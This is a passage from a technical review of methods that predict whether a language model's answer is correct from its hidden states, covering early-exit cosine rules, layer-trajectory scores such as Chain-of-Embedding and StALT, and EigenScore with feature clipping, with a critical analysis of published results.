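| 0.995 | 0.375 | 1.00 |

At a threshold of 0.986, the rule skips about a third of the computation and loses almost a third of the accuracy, while at 0.995 it skips almost no computation. These thresholds correspond to angles of 9.6 and 5.7 degrees, a difference of only 3.9 degrees. Neighbouring states are nearly parallel anyway, so almost every token may meet a threshold that sounds strict.

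This may partly explain why the cosine performed poorly in CALM, which searched thresholds 0.05 apart. On GPT-2 XL, that search would go from 1.00 straight to 0.95 and skip the entire useful range. The problem could have been milder in CALM's small T5, whose layers may change the state's direction more.

With finer thresholds, the cosine was nearly as accurate as the softmax margin at low speeds. At a speedup of about 1.13, accuracy was 0.353 for the cosine and 0.359 for the softmax margin. At higher speeds the softmax margin was clearly better, with an accuracy of 0.317 at a speedup of 1.37, while the cosine's accuracy had fallen to 0.306 at a speedup of 1.29.

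Lioubashevski and colleagues trained a classifier on the hidden state to detect whether the top token was already fixed, and it did better than both. At a speedup of 1.19, its accuracy was 0.400, compared with 0.333 for the cosine rule. That is higher than the cosine rule's accuracy even when it ran nearly the whole network. A method meant to reproduce the full model's prediction should not be that much more accurate than the full model, so the size of the advantage deserves some caution.

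More recent evidence is less favourable to the cosine. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) compared states at adjacent layers halfway through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, though the paper does not say whether the comparison was a cosine. Kaplan tested how well this comparison predicted whether the middle layer's token was acceptable. A token counted as acceptable if it was among the full model's most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. The rank correlation was between −0.12 and 0.11, and the comparison selected tokens no better than chance. Centring the states first made no difference. A classifier on the same hidden states had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.75, and the token probabilities from a small trained converter had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85.

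Probabilities can mislead too. *SpecBound* (2026) reports that shallow layers often assign high probability to the wrong token, and it corrects for this by dividing the logits at layer ℓ of L by a temperature

$$T_\ell = 1 + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

where α is a positive constant. This lowers the top probability most in the first layers and leaves the last layer unchanged. A single cosine threshold for every layer has no such correction, although the normal cosine between neighbours also varies with depth.

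### Newer models settle late

Two neighbouring states can be almost parallel while both are far from the final state. Suppose twenty layers each add an update at a right angle to everything before it, and the cosine between neighbouring states is always 0.97. The cosine between the first state and the last is then 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54.

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, therefore compared each layer with the final layer. They tested eight models, from Llama 2 to OpenAI's 2025 open model GPT-OSS-20B, on 100 prompts from each of four datasets covering science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They measured the cosine similarity between the two layers' hidden states and between their logits, as well as the overlap between their ten top-ranked tokens.

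In most models, all three measures started low and rose gradually. In Llama 2 7B the rise began early and was fairly smooth, while newer models such as Llama 3 8B stayed below moderate similarity for most of the network and rose sharply near the end. The measures did not always agree. In Qwen2-7B the top-ten lists began to overlap while the cosine between logits was still low or even negative. In GPT-OSS-20B the logits resembled the final ones from early on, but the top-ten lists kept changing.

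Wei and colleagues then tested an exit rule that compared each layer's logits with the final logits, which a rule would not have in practice when deciding whether to stop early. They chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while losing no more than five points of accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the rule could skip 7.3% of layers in GPT-OSS-20B and 4.7% in Llama 2 7B, but less than 0.4% in Llama 3 8B, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B. They also tried a rule based on hidden states on Qwen3-8B with school mathematics problems. It preserved accuracy but also skipped very few layers. In their view, similar hidden states are necessary but not sufficient for a safe exit.

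These results are less discouraging for confidence scores than for attempts to make a model faster, because a confidence score can be computed after every layer has run, using the similarity between each layer and the last. A bigger problem for confidence scores is the finding that the similarity between hidden states varied little from one token to the next, and that the pattern across layers seemed to be mainly a property of the model. If the similarity curve across layers looks much the same for every answer, any information about a particular answer must be in small deviations from it.

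### Why a small turn can change the token

One dominant coordinate can keep the cosine between two layers' states close to 1 even when the prediction changes. For example, in the state (1, −1, 20), the first two numbers are the logits of the two possible tokens, and the third affects neither. The first token has a probability of 88%. If a layer adds (−2, 2, 0), the state becomes (−1, 1, 20) and that probability drops to 12%, but the cosine between the two states is 398/402, or 0.990.

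If the two tokens are closer in probability, a much smaller change in the vector's direction is enough to change the top token. The vectors (0.1, −0.1, 20) and (−0.1, 0.1, 20) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but moving from the first to the second lowers the first token's probability from 55% to 45%, so the other token becomes the top one.

In the later layers, the leading candidates for the next token often have close scores. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) tracked the top token through the layers of four models, using a small trained converter to read each layer. On multiple-choice questions, the valid letters reached the top of the ranking in the first half of the network, and in Pythia-6.9B the lead then kept switching between them. A cosine of 0.99 between layers in this part of the network is therefore very weak evidence of which letter will win.

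A low cosine between layers also doesn't show that the top token is still in doubt, because the state can keep changing after that token has settled. Geva and colleagues found large updates in the last layers that promoted rare tokens without changing the top-ranked ones. Lioubashevski and colleagues found that after the top token had settled, later layers tended to settle the second-ranked token, then the third.

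### Settled does not mean correct

Even a perfect exit score would predict only whether the current token matches the model's final token. If the model has learned a common misconception, its wrong answer can settle as firmly as a right one. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP*, show this in a version of BERT that has a classifier at every layer and classifies the sentiment of film reviews. They label some reviews "fake confidence" because the model becomes confident in the wrong class.

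Lioubashevski and colleagues found that even in an untrained GPT-2 XL with random weights, the top tokens tended to become fixed in order of rank before the last layer. The predictions were meaningless, so this saturation came from the architecture rather than from anything the model had learned.

Agreement on individual tokens does not ensure that the model gives the same answer. Kaplan tested three models that each solved 60 out of 60 arithmetic problems. When allowed to exit halfway through their layers whenever the top token's probability exceeded 0.7, they solved only 10, 12 and 28. In the model that solved 12, about 87% of the middle layer's tokens on such problems were acceptable to the full model, even without the probability threshold. But a response had about 200 tokens, and perhaps five of them contained the answer. On a problem about a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons, the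 early-exit version wrote a plausible introduction and then "Miles: 1000".

Gupta and colleagues found that words like "the" and "of" settle earlier than nouns and verbs, and that the first token of a multi-token fact, such as "New" in "New York City", settles later than the rest. A confidence score that averages agreement between layers over a whole answer could therefore be higher for a long, formulaic answer than for a bare "New York City", even when both are equally correct.

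Early settling could still be related to correctness, since easy tokens may both settle early and tend to be right. Lioubashevski and colleagues found some evidence for this in cases where GPT-2 XL's top token was wrong. The second-ranked token was right 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, compared with 17% if it settled only at the last layer.

On difficult reasoning problems the relationship seems to reverse, and answers with more late-settling tokens tend to be more accurate. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, measured when each token's probabilities first came close to the final ones, using a distance between distributions instead of a cosine. For each answer they calculated the share of tokens that settled only in roughly the last 15% of layers. They drew 25 answers to each question from eight model variants on four mathematics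 and science benchmarks, sorted the answers into five groups by this share, and compared the groups' accuracy. The average correlation between share and accuracy was 0.687, compared with 0.527 for a standard confidence score, the average log probability of the answer's tokens.

A correlation across five group averages can be strong even when the score predicts individual answers poorly. The sign also varied, with a correlation of −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on one mathematics contest. But if the general pattern holds, a score that increases with early settling would be higher for the less accurate answers on this kind of problem.

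## Does the path through the layers differ between right and wrong answers?

In most of the models researchers have tested, the path through the layers differs between right and wrong answers. The hidden states change direction less from layer to layer for right answers in some models, and more in others. The methods in this section summarise the path of a whole answer from the first layer to the last, whereas an early-exit rule uses one token at a time. Researchers then test whether the summary predicts correctness.

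### Two measures of a detour

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average the hidden states of all the answer's tokens at each layer. This gives a chain of vectors from h₀, the input embeddings, to h_L, the last layer. For each pair of neighbours they compute a distance and an angle:

$$M_l = \lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert, \qquad A_l = \arccos\big(\cos(h_l, h_{l+1})\big)$$

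They divide each distance by the direct distance from h₀ to h_L and average over the L steps to get Mag. To get Ang, they divide each angle by the direct angle between h₀ and h_L and average in the same way. The steps of a path add up to at least the direct distance between its ends, and the same is true of angles, so Mag measures how much of a detour the path makes in distance and Ang measures how much it makes in direction.

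Wang and colleagues found that right answers tend to have a higher Mag and a lower Ang, so their first score, CoE-R, is simply Mag − Ang. Their second score, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow of length M_l pointing in the direction A_l, adds the arrows together, and divides the length of the total by L:

$$\text{CoE-C} = \frac{1}{L}\left|\sum_{l=0}^{L-1} M_l\, e^{iA_l}\right|$$

CoE-C does not divide by the direct distance or angle. The table shows how to calculate both scores for two answers in a three-layer network. Both paths start at (3, 0) and end at (0, 4), so the direct distance is 5 and the direct angle is 90 degrees.

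| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| States | (3, 0), (3, 4), (6, 8), (0, 4) | (3, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 4) |
| Distances | 4, 5, 7.2 | 3.2, 1.4, 4.1 |
| Angles | 53°, 0°, 37° | 90°, 90°, 90° |
| Total distance ÷ 5 | 3.24 | 1.74 |
| Total angle ÷ 90° | 1 | 3 |
| CoE-R | 0.75 | −0.42 |
| CoE-C | 5.06 | 2.90 |

The first path moves far from the origin and returns, turning in the same direction throughout. The second stays near the origin and swings back and forth. By both scores, the first answer is more likely to be right.

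But the scores use the angle very differently. Adding the same amount to every angle rotates all the arrows together and leaves the length of their total unchanged. The second answer's CoE-C would still be 2.90 if its three turns were each 10 degrees instead of 90 and the distances stayed the same. The turns affect CoE-C only when they differ between layers. When they are similar, CoE-C is close to the average distance.

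### How much comes from the angle?

Wang and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models, from Llama 2 7B to Qwen2-72B, on six datasets covering mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Each model wrote one answer per question, which counted as correct if it exactly matched the reference. CoE-C's AUROC, averaged over the models, was 0.752 on mathematics and between 0.635 and 0.650 in the other three domains. The best of ten other label-free scores, which included token probability and EigenScore, averaged 0.661 on mathematics and between 0.552 and 0.593 elsewhere. Computing the scores took about a millisecond per answer, while generating the answer took 12.6 seconds.

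They also tested the angle and the distance separately, treating a smaller angle or a larger distance as a sign of correctness.

| Model | Measure | Mathematics | Reasoning | Knowledge | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Angle only | 0.717 | 0.627 | 0.639 | 0.643 |
| Llama 3 8B | Distance only | 0.745 | 0.556 | 0.618 | 0.569 |
| Qwen2-7B | Angle only | 0.681 | 0.645 | 0.619 | 0.695 |
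| Qwen2-7B | Distance only | 0.757 | 0.620 | 0.611 | 0.710 |

The angle contains information about correctness. In Llama 3 8B, it did better than distance in every domain except mathematics, and combining the two added little. CoE-R was within 0.01 of the angle alone in all four domains, and CoE-C was within 0.02 of the distance alone, as expected from its formula.

The angle may also partly reflect the length of the states. Wang and colleagues plotted the average paths and found that the middle states of wrong answers were closer to the origin. Adding the same vector turns a shorter state further, so wrong answers could have larger angles even if the layers added the same vectors to them as to right answers.

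With Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics, CoE-R had an AUROC of only 0.384, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, while distance alone scored 0.749 and CoE-C scored 0.772. CoE-R is the distance measure minus the angle measure, so the angle must have ranked this model's answers the wrong way round, strongly enough to outweigh the distance. Flipping the sign of CoE-R would raise its AUROC to 0.616, but knowing to flip it requires answers already marked right or wrong, and the method's main attraction is that it doesn't need them.

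### In reasoning models the sign often flips

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested five of them, along with two models without this training. They measured two kinds of movement for the token at position t and layer l:

$$\Delta_{\text{time}} = \lVert h_t^{l} - h_{t-1}^{l} \rVert, \qquad \Delta_{\text{layer}} = \lVert h_t^{l} - h_t^{l-1} \rVert$$

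The first compares a token with the previous token at the same layer, and the second compares neighbouring layers for the same token. The StALT score averages the movement between tokens, giving more weight to layers where the state has just changed a lot. In the Qwen3 models, putting all the weight on the layer with the largest change gave the same AUROC to four decimal places, so the weighting effectively chooses a single layer for each token.

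They then replaced the distances with cosines. The table gives the AUROC on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when a high distance or cosine is taken as a sign of a right answer. The distance and cosine columns for tokens are simple averages, without StALT's layer weighting.

| Model | Token to token, distance | Token to token, cosine | Layer to layer, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
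| Qwen3-4B | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (non-reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (non-reasoning) | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

Furuya and Tanimura describe the cosine versions as much weaker in reasoning models and conclude that the signal is mainly in the size of the movement, not its direction. But in their results for the three Qwen3 models, the cosine between tokens, with its sign flipped, scores 0.81, 0.83 and 0.84, which is at least as good as the distance. The cosine does worse than the distance on the harder competition problems in MATH-500, where the flipped cosine between tokens scores 0.64 to 0.67, the distance scores 0.67 to 0.72, and the cosine between layers is at chance.

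The larger problem is that the direction of the relationship changes between models. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a high cosine between layers was the best predictor of a right answer among all the scores tested on GSM8K, while in Qwen3-8B a high cosine predicted a wrong answer. The relationship between distance and correctness also reversed, so switching from cosine to distance doesn't solve the problem. Sorting models into reasoning and non-reasoning doesn't solve it either. On MATH-500, CoE-R scored 0.68 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.73 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B but only 0.29 in Qwen3-8B, yet it scored 0.72 in SmolLM3-3B, which is also a reasoning model.

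The greater movement in right answers fits Chen and colleagues' finding that answers with more late-settling tokens tend to be more accurate on hard problems. However, accuracy can also rise while movement falls. When Furuya and Tanimura trained Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to the same problems they tested it on, its accuracy rose slightly while its StALT score fell steadily.

### Is it just the length of the answer?

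Reasoning models tend to write more when they get a problem wrong, so Furuya and Tanimura included a baseline that treats a shorter answer as more likely to be right. It only counts tokens and requires no access to the model's internals. On GSM8K it scored 0.82 to 0.83 in the three Qwen3 models, compared with 0.81 to 0.84 for StALT. In Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500 it scored 0.79, higher than any score based on hidden states.

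StALT probably measures something besides length. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 0.70 and 0.72 in the two larger Qwen3 models, against 0.66 and 0.68 for the token count. Furuya and Tanimura also grouped Qwen3-4B's answers to MATH-500 by length and found that StALT still predicted correctness within the groups. But they ran this check on only one model and one dataset, and didn't include the cosine versions.

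Length can affect Chain-of-Embedding more directly, because it averages the tokens' vectors before measuring the angle between layers. Suppose each token's state has a shared part of length 4, which stays the same from one layer to the next, and an individual part of length 3, which the next layer replaces with a vector of the same length at a right angle. For one token, the cosine between the layers is 16/25, or 0.64. If the individual parts point in unrelated directions, averaging nine tokens shrinks the individual part to length 1 and raises the cosine to 16/17, or 0.94. With 100 tokens it is 0.994. The longer answer therefore appears to change less between layers, even though each of its tokens changed just as much.

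This could help explain why CoE-R fails in the Qwen3 models, where wrong answers are longer. It can't be the whole explanation, because wrong answers are also longer in Llama 3.1 8B, where CoE-R works. Wang and colleagues did not include answer length among their ten baselines, so it is unclear how much of their result would remain if they had.

### Comparing every layer with the last

Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, rely on the cosine more heavily. For each token they compute the cosine between its state at every layer and its state at the last layer. They smooth this curve and find its sharpest bend, at layer τ, ignoring the first few layers. They then compute two numbers:

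- **Stability** is 1 minus the variance of the cosine from layer 1 to layer τ.
- **Convergence** is the average rise in the cosine per layer from τ to the last layer.

The token's score is the average of the two. To score a whole answer, they weight each token by the last token's attention to it, using the attention head with the most widely spread attention.

The convergence part has an odd consequence. The cosine of the last layer with itself is 1, so the rises add up to 1 minus the cosine at the bend:

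$$\text{Convergence} = \frac{1 - s_\tau}{L - \tau}$$

In a 32-layer model with a bend at layer 24, a token whose state at the bend has a cosine of 0.6 with its final state gets a convergence score of 0.05, while a token with a cosine of 0.9 gets only 0.0125. Convergence is therefore higher for tokens that approach their final state late and steeply, whereas an early-exit rule would treat early closeness as a sign of confidence.

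Bu and colleagues tested six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. The method's AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.84 and was higher than every baseline's. With Llama 8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.751 for semantic entropy. The method needs only one answer per question, and a full run took about one hour instead of 25.

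The results for the separate parts are hard to reconcile with this. In Qwen 7B on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions, stability alone scored 0.511 and convergence alone 0.474, but together they scored 0.767. Most of the other combinations of model and dataset show a similar jump. Two scores near chance can combine into a good one if their errors cancel. The position of the bend might cause this, since a later bend tends to lower stability, by including more of the curve's rise, and to raise convergence, by leaving fewer layers to divide by. Bu and colleagues describe the parts as complementary and do not test for cancellation. Until somebody reproduces the result, it is weaker evidence than it appears from the headline numbers.

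### Does the signal transfer?

A score that needs no training can't overfit to training questions. Wang and colleagues compared theirs, CoE, with two trained probes in Llama 3 8B. One probe, ITI, was trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On that dataset ITI scored 0.835, against 0.747 for CoE-C. On the MATH dataset ITI fell to 0.460, while CoE-C scored 0.750. CoE also did better than the other label-free scores in almost all of the 11 languages of a translated set of school mathematics problems. So the sign seems fairly stable across subjects and languages within a single model, though it is not stable across models.

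Training a classifier on the cosines solves the sign problem, but the classifier may fail on new material. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested this in six models that handle both English and Arabic. They took every second layer, converted each hidden state into a probability distribution with a softmax, and computed the cosine and another distance between successive layers. They then trained a small neural network on these numbers, along with similar measurements of attention and the token probabilities, to detect answers that GPT-4o had judged false.

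The softmax makes the cosine even more dependent on the largest coordinates. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a raw cosine of 0.990, and applying a softmax to each raises it to within 0.00000001 of 1.

The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models. HalluScore is a separate set of questions written in Arabic.

| Trained on | Tested on TruthfulQA, English | Tested on TruthfulQA, Arabic | Tested on HalluScore |
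|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, English | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA, Arabic | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| HalluScore | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Changing the questions within Arabic lowered the detector's scores only slightly. Changing the language lowered them much more, even when the questions were translations of each other. These scores are averages, and individual models differed widely. When trained on English and tested on Arabic, the detector scored 0.78 for Phi-4-mini but 0.43 for SILMA, a model optimised for Arabic. The HalluScore column is the least certain, because its test set had only 206 questions and the models answered most of them wrongly.

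To transfer the detector between languages, Alansari and colleagues rescaled the features separately in each language, so it needs a batch of answers in the new language, but not labels for them. Of the three groups of features, the hidden-state measurements were the most useful overall, but they include both the cosine and the other distance, so the results don't show how much the cosine contributed.

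*Trust in One Round* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents an external method, Structural Confidence, although it describes the method as based on the model's hidden-state trajectory. The answers came from GPT-4o, whose hidden states are not public, so the researchers gave the question and answer to BERT and used BERT's states instead. These states can reflect only the finished text. The method's score comes from a classifier rather than a cosine. The classifier is trained on 70 numbers computed from the sequence of BERT's final-layer states, mostly distances between tokens and measures of how smoothly the sequence varies.

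Those numbers alone gave an AUROC of 0.573 on general fact-checking, 0.460 on scientific claims and 0.543 on biographies. Adding a sentence embedding raised the AUROC to 0.683 on general fact-checking and 0.686 on biographies, but lowered it to 0.335 on scientific claims. The embedding alone scored 0.682 on general fact-checking and 0.683 on biographies, so it accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The shape of BERT's path through the text seems to contain very little information about whether GPT-4o was right.

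### Similarity over time can mean convergence or a loop

The cosine between a state and an earlier state at the same layer shows whether the model has returned to a similar state. A return could mean that the model has reached a solution or that it is looping without making progress.

*Hidden-State Signals in Iterative LLM Repair*, a report posted on a Hugging Face forum, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly tried to repair a program with five interdependent bugs. Every 50 tokens, the experimenter saved the last token's state at layer 27, near the end of the network, and computed its cosine similarity to each earlier saved state. The highest similarity sometimes rose before the output began to repeat itself. In two cases it revealed a loop that detectors looking for repeated text missed, because the versions the model produced differed on the surface.

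The cosine was also high when the model had found a correct solution and was staying with it, so an intervention that changed the prompt whenever the cosine was high interrupted both good and bad runs. The model succeeded in 2 of 8 runs with the intervention and 3 of 8 without it. With only one task and eight runs per condition, that difference is too small to show whether the intervention did harm. But a few clear cases are enough to show that a high cosine can occur in either kind of run.

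Gupta and Kumar, in *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, look for the opposite pattern. They monitor one layer as the model generates each token and treat an abrupt reversal in direction, combined with a change in entropy, as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. The system then goes back to an earlier point and adds a vector to the hidden state to steer the model elsewhere. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the system solved 44.0% of MATH-500. That figure is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how often a reversal coincided with an error.

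Furuya and Tanimura found that a low cosine between successive tokens, averaged over the whole answer, was a sign of a right answer in the Qwen3 models. One sudden reversal hardly changes an average over thousands of tokens, so both findings could be true. The definition of a score based on similarity over time needs to specify the interval between the states and whether the score uses the average, the highest value or a sudden drop.

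## Do sampled answers that lie close together inside the model tend to be right?

Sampled answers to short factual questions tend to be right when their hidden states lie close together, and this closeness usually predicts correctness somewhat better than overlap in the answers' wording. But when a model repeats the same mistake across samples, the wrong answers also lie close together, so the model looks as confident as if it were right. On mathematics problems with written working, the best-known internal measure of agreement predicted correctness no better than guessing.

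### Ten answers and one determinant

That measure is EigenScore, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *INSIDE*. It relies on the idea that a model which knows an answer will keep giving it, while a model which is guessing will give different answers. It works as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 0.5.
2. For each answer, take the last token's hidden state at a middle layer (layer 17 in LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model from Meta).
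3. Subtract the average of each vector's own coordinates from that vector.
4. Compute the dot product of every pair of vectors, including each vector with itself, and put the results in a 10 × 10 matrix Σ.
5. Add a small constant α = 0.001 to each diagonal entry, take the logarithm of the determinant, and divide by the number of answers K.

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

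The λs are the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how far the vectors extend in each of ten perpendicular directions. A low EigenScore means that the sampled answers agree. If all ten vectors are the same, for example, one eigenvalue is large and the other nine are 0.001, so the score is very low.

EigenScore gives one number per question, so in Lin and colleagues' terms it measures uncertainty rather than confidence in a particular answer. Chen and colleagues tested it by having the model write a separate answer and checking how well the score predicted whether that answer was correct.

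### How close is this to a cosine?

Suppose there are only two answers, their vectors have length 1 after step 3, and α is zero. The matrix has 1s on the diagonal and the cosine c in the other two places, so its determinant is 1 − c²:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - c^2)$$

With natural logarithms, the EigenScore is −0.83 at c = 0.9 and −0.14 at c = 0.5. As long as c is positive, a higher cosine gives a lower EigenScore, so the two measures would rank questions in the same order and have the same AUROC.

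INSIDE doesn't scale the vectors to length 1, however. If their lengths are a and b, the score becomes

$$E = \log a + \log b + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - c^2)$$

EigenScore can differ between two questions whose sampled answers have exactly the same cosines, because it also depends on the vectors' lengths. Doubling the length of one vector raises the score by 0.69, about as much as lowering the cosine from 0.9 to 0.5.

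With more than two answers, EigenScore also differs from the average cosine. For example, four vectors of length 1 can form two pairs of identical vectors, with the pairs at a right angle to each other, or they can all differ, with a cosine of 1/3 between every two vectors. The average cosine is 1/3 in both cases, but with α = 0.001, EigenScore is −3.11 in the first case and −0.13 in the second.

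The identical pairs cause the difference. Two samples with the same tokens have the same hidden states, so each exact repeat of any string adds an eigenvalue of zero, which α increases to 0.001.

INSIDE gives an example in which LLaMA-7B was asked who said "have you no sense of decency" and correctly answered Joseph Nye Welch. Of the ten sampled answers, five named Welch, four named Joseph McCarthy and one named Stalin. The samples contained only five different strings, and exactly five of the ten eigenvalues were above 0.001. The EigenScore was −1.85 (the published scores use base-10 logarithms), below the cut-off of −1.74, so the model counted as confident even though half its samples named somebody else.

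On short answers, EigenScore therefore partly measures how many different strings the model sampled. Chen and colleagues did not compare it with a simple count of different strings, so it is unclear how much the hidden states add.

### Two kinds of centring

Step 3 leaves most of a dominant coordinate in place, unlike the centring that corrects for anisotropy, which is easy to confuse with it. For example, Step 3 only lowers the cosine between (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) from 0.990 to 0.984.

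Other implementations centre across the samples instead, subtracting the samples' average vector and so removing what the answers share. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect false answers, does this by using the covariance across samples. With only two answers, the centred vectors always point in opposite directions, so the score depends only on the distance between the original vectors, not on their cosine.

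The same implementation averages the states of all the answer's tokens and uses the last layer by default, whereas INSIDE uses the last token at a middle layer. "EigenScores" reported in two papers may therefore measure different things.

### Results on short factual answers

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on four question-answering datasets. CoQA and SQuAD include a passage that contains the answer, while Natural Questions and TriviaQA require the model to answer from memory. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-7B.

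| Score | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.804 | 0.815 | 0.765 | 0.827 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.826 |
| Token probability, one answer | 0.641 | 0.575 | 0.740 | 0.836 |

EigenScore did best on the first three datasets. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words, token probability computed from a single answer did slightly better. The pattern was similar in LLaMA-13B and in OPT-6.7B, another Meta model.

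In these results, an answer counted as correct if its sentence embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of the reference answer. This could favour a method based on embeddings, but EigenScore's advantage over word overlap on CoQA was larger when answers had to match the reference exactly (0.830 against 0.761).

Comparing hidden states can help when sampled answers use different words for nearly the same thing. When Chen and colleagues asked a model from whom the United States won its independence, the samples included "britain", "england" and "great britain". The model's answer, "britain", was classified as wrong based on the low word overlap between samples, but as right based on its EigenScore of −2.23.

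Hidden states can also reveal differences between answers with similar wording. When asked where Canada's Highway of Heroes starts and ends, the model gave answers such as "start in ottawa and end in toronto" and "it starts in toronto and ends in ottawa", along with several other pairs of places. The answers shared enough words for the word-overlap measure to accept the wrong answer, but EigenScore, at −1.05, flagged it. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

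Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) later got less favourable results in *Consistency Is the Key*, which tested INSIDE on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with three question-answering datasets. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores the share of wrong answers on this measure, instead of 0.5, so their figures are not comparable with an AUROC. INSIDE scored between 0.54 and 0.68. On Natural Questions with Qwen2.5, it scored 0.54, the lowest of the six methods tested, while a method that prompts the model to check its answer against other samples scored 0.80. On WebQA, a set of factual questions, the two methods tied at 0.68 with Qwen2.5.

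### Which settings matter?

On CoQA with LLaMA-7B, states from layers near the middle worked much better than those from the first or final layers. The final layers prepare the next token, so they may retain less about the whole answer, though the experiment did not test this.

**Pooling.** The last token's state worked better than the average over all the answer's tokens, perhaps because averaging strengthens what the tokens share.

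On Natural Questions, the AUROC rose with the number of samples up to about 15, then levelled off. Chen and colleagues recommend 20 samples as the best balance between accuracy and computing time, although they used ten in their main experiments. Generating the answers takes nearly all of that time, since computing EigenScore takes only about 0.06 seconds.

Agreement-based scores worked best at sampling temperatures between 0.1 and 1 and became much worse above 1. Too high a temperature makes samples differ even when the model can answer correctly, while too low a temperature makes them identical even when the model is uncertain.

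### Ten identical mistakes

When asked which team had won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA-7B answered "the detroit red wings" in every sample, but the correct answer is the Montreal Canadiens. When asked what the German princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor were called, it correctly answered "electors" every time. EigenScore was −2.63 for both questions, so no cut-off could separate the wrong answer from the right one.

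Changing the layer or the formula wouldn't help. Ten copies of the same string have identical vectors at every layer, so their cosines are all 1 whether the string is true or false. A formula that uses the vectors' length could score different strings differently, but nothing in the method makes length a sign of truth.

The misconception questions in TruthfulQA should expose this weakness. EigenScore still classified 76.7% of answers correctly when the model received five prompts from the dataset, and 81.3% when it received 50. Word overlap classified 73.6% correctly in both cases. These figures are probably optimistic, because Chen and colleagues chose the cut-off that best balanced the two kinds of error. The figures also don't show how many of the wrong answers were the same in every sample.

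### Clipping extreme activations

Chen and colleagues tried to make the model less likely to repeat itself. They noticed some extremely large values in the second-to-last layer and suspected that these make the model overconfident. Of four example questions, the two with identical samples averaged 15 and 13 extreme values, and the two with varied samples averaged 2 and 3.

Their remedy, feature clipping, stores the states of 3,000 recent tokens. For each coordinate, it sets limits that cut off the highest 0.2% and lowest 0.2% of stored values. When the model produces a value outside those limits, clipping replaces it with the nearest limit. A coordinate that is always large stays large, because its limits come from its own past values.

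EigenScore is computed from a middle layer and clipping acts near the end of the network, so clipping helps mainly by changing which tokens the model samples. It can therefore help other agreement scores. The largest gain in AUROC from clipping was 0.018, for word overlap on CoQA with LLaMA-7B. EigenScore's gains were between 0.006 and 0.012.

The EigenScore results in the table above include clipping, but the word-overlap results do not. When both methods use clipping, EigenScore's lead for LLaMA-7B shrinks from 0.056 to 0.038 on CoQA and from 0.027 to 0.017 on Natural Questions.

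The gain from clipping also depends on how the limits are set. With limits from the current question alone, EigenScore's AUROC on CoQA was 0.781, lower than the 0.793 without clipping. Limits computed in advance from a batch of questions raised it to 0.799 on CoQA but slightly lowered it on Natural Questions.

Chen and colleagues give three examples of what clipping does to repeated answers:

| Question | Answer in every sample | Reference answer | EigenScore before | EigenScore after |
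|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sang on "The Great Gig in the Sky"? | Freddie Mercury | Clare Torry | −2.63 | −2.38 |
| What are the top five wine-producing states? | California | Washington | −2.42 | −1.32 |
| Who are you in *Assassin's Creed 4*? | Edward Kenway | third-person perspective | −2.67 | −1.68 |

Only the last two scores rise above the cut-off of −1.74, and both belong to answers marked as errors because the benchmark's reference answers are wrong. California is the largest wine producer in the United States, and Edward Kenway is the character the player controls. Measured against those reference answers, clipping catches two errors out of three, but the only clear mistake is Freddie Mercury. Clipping changed one sample of that answer to "claire torry" and left the score well below the cut-off.

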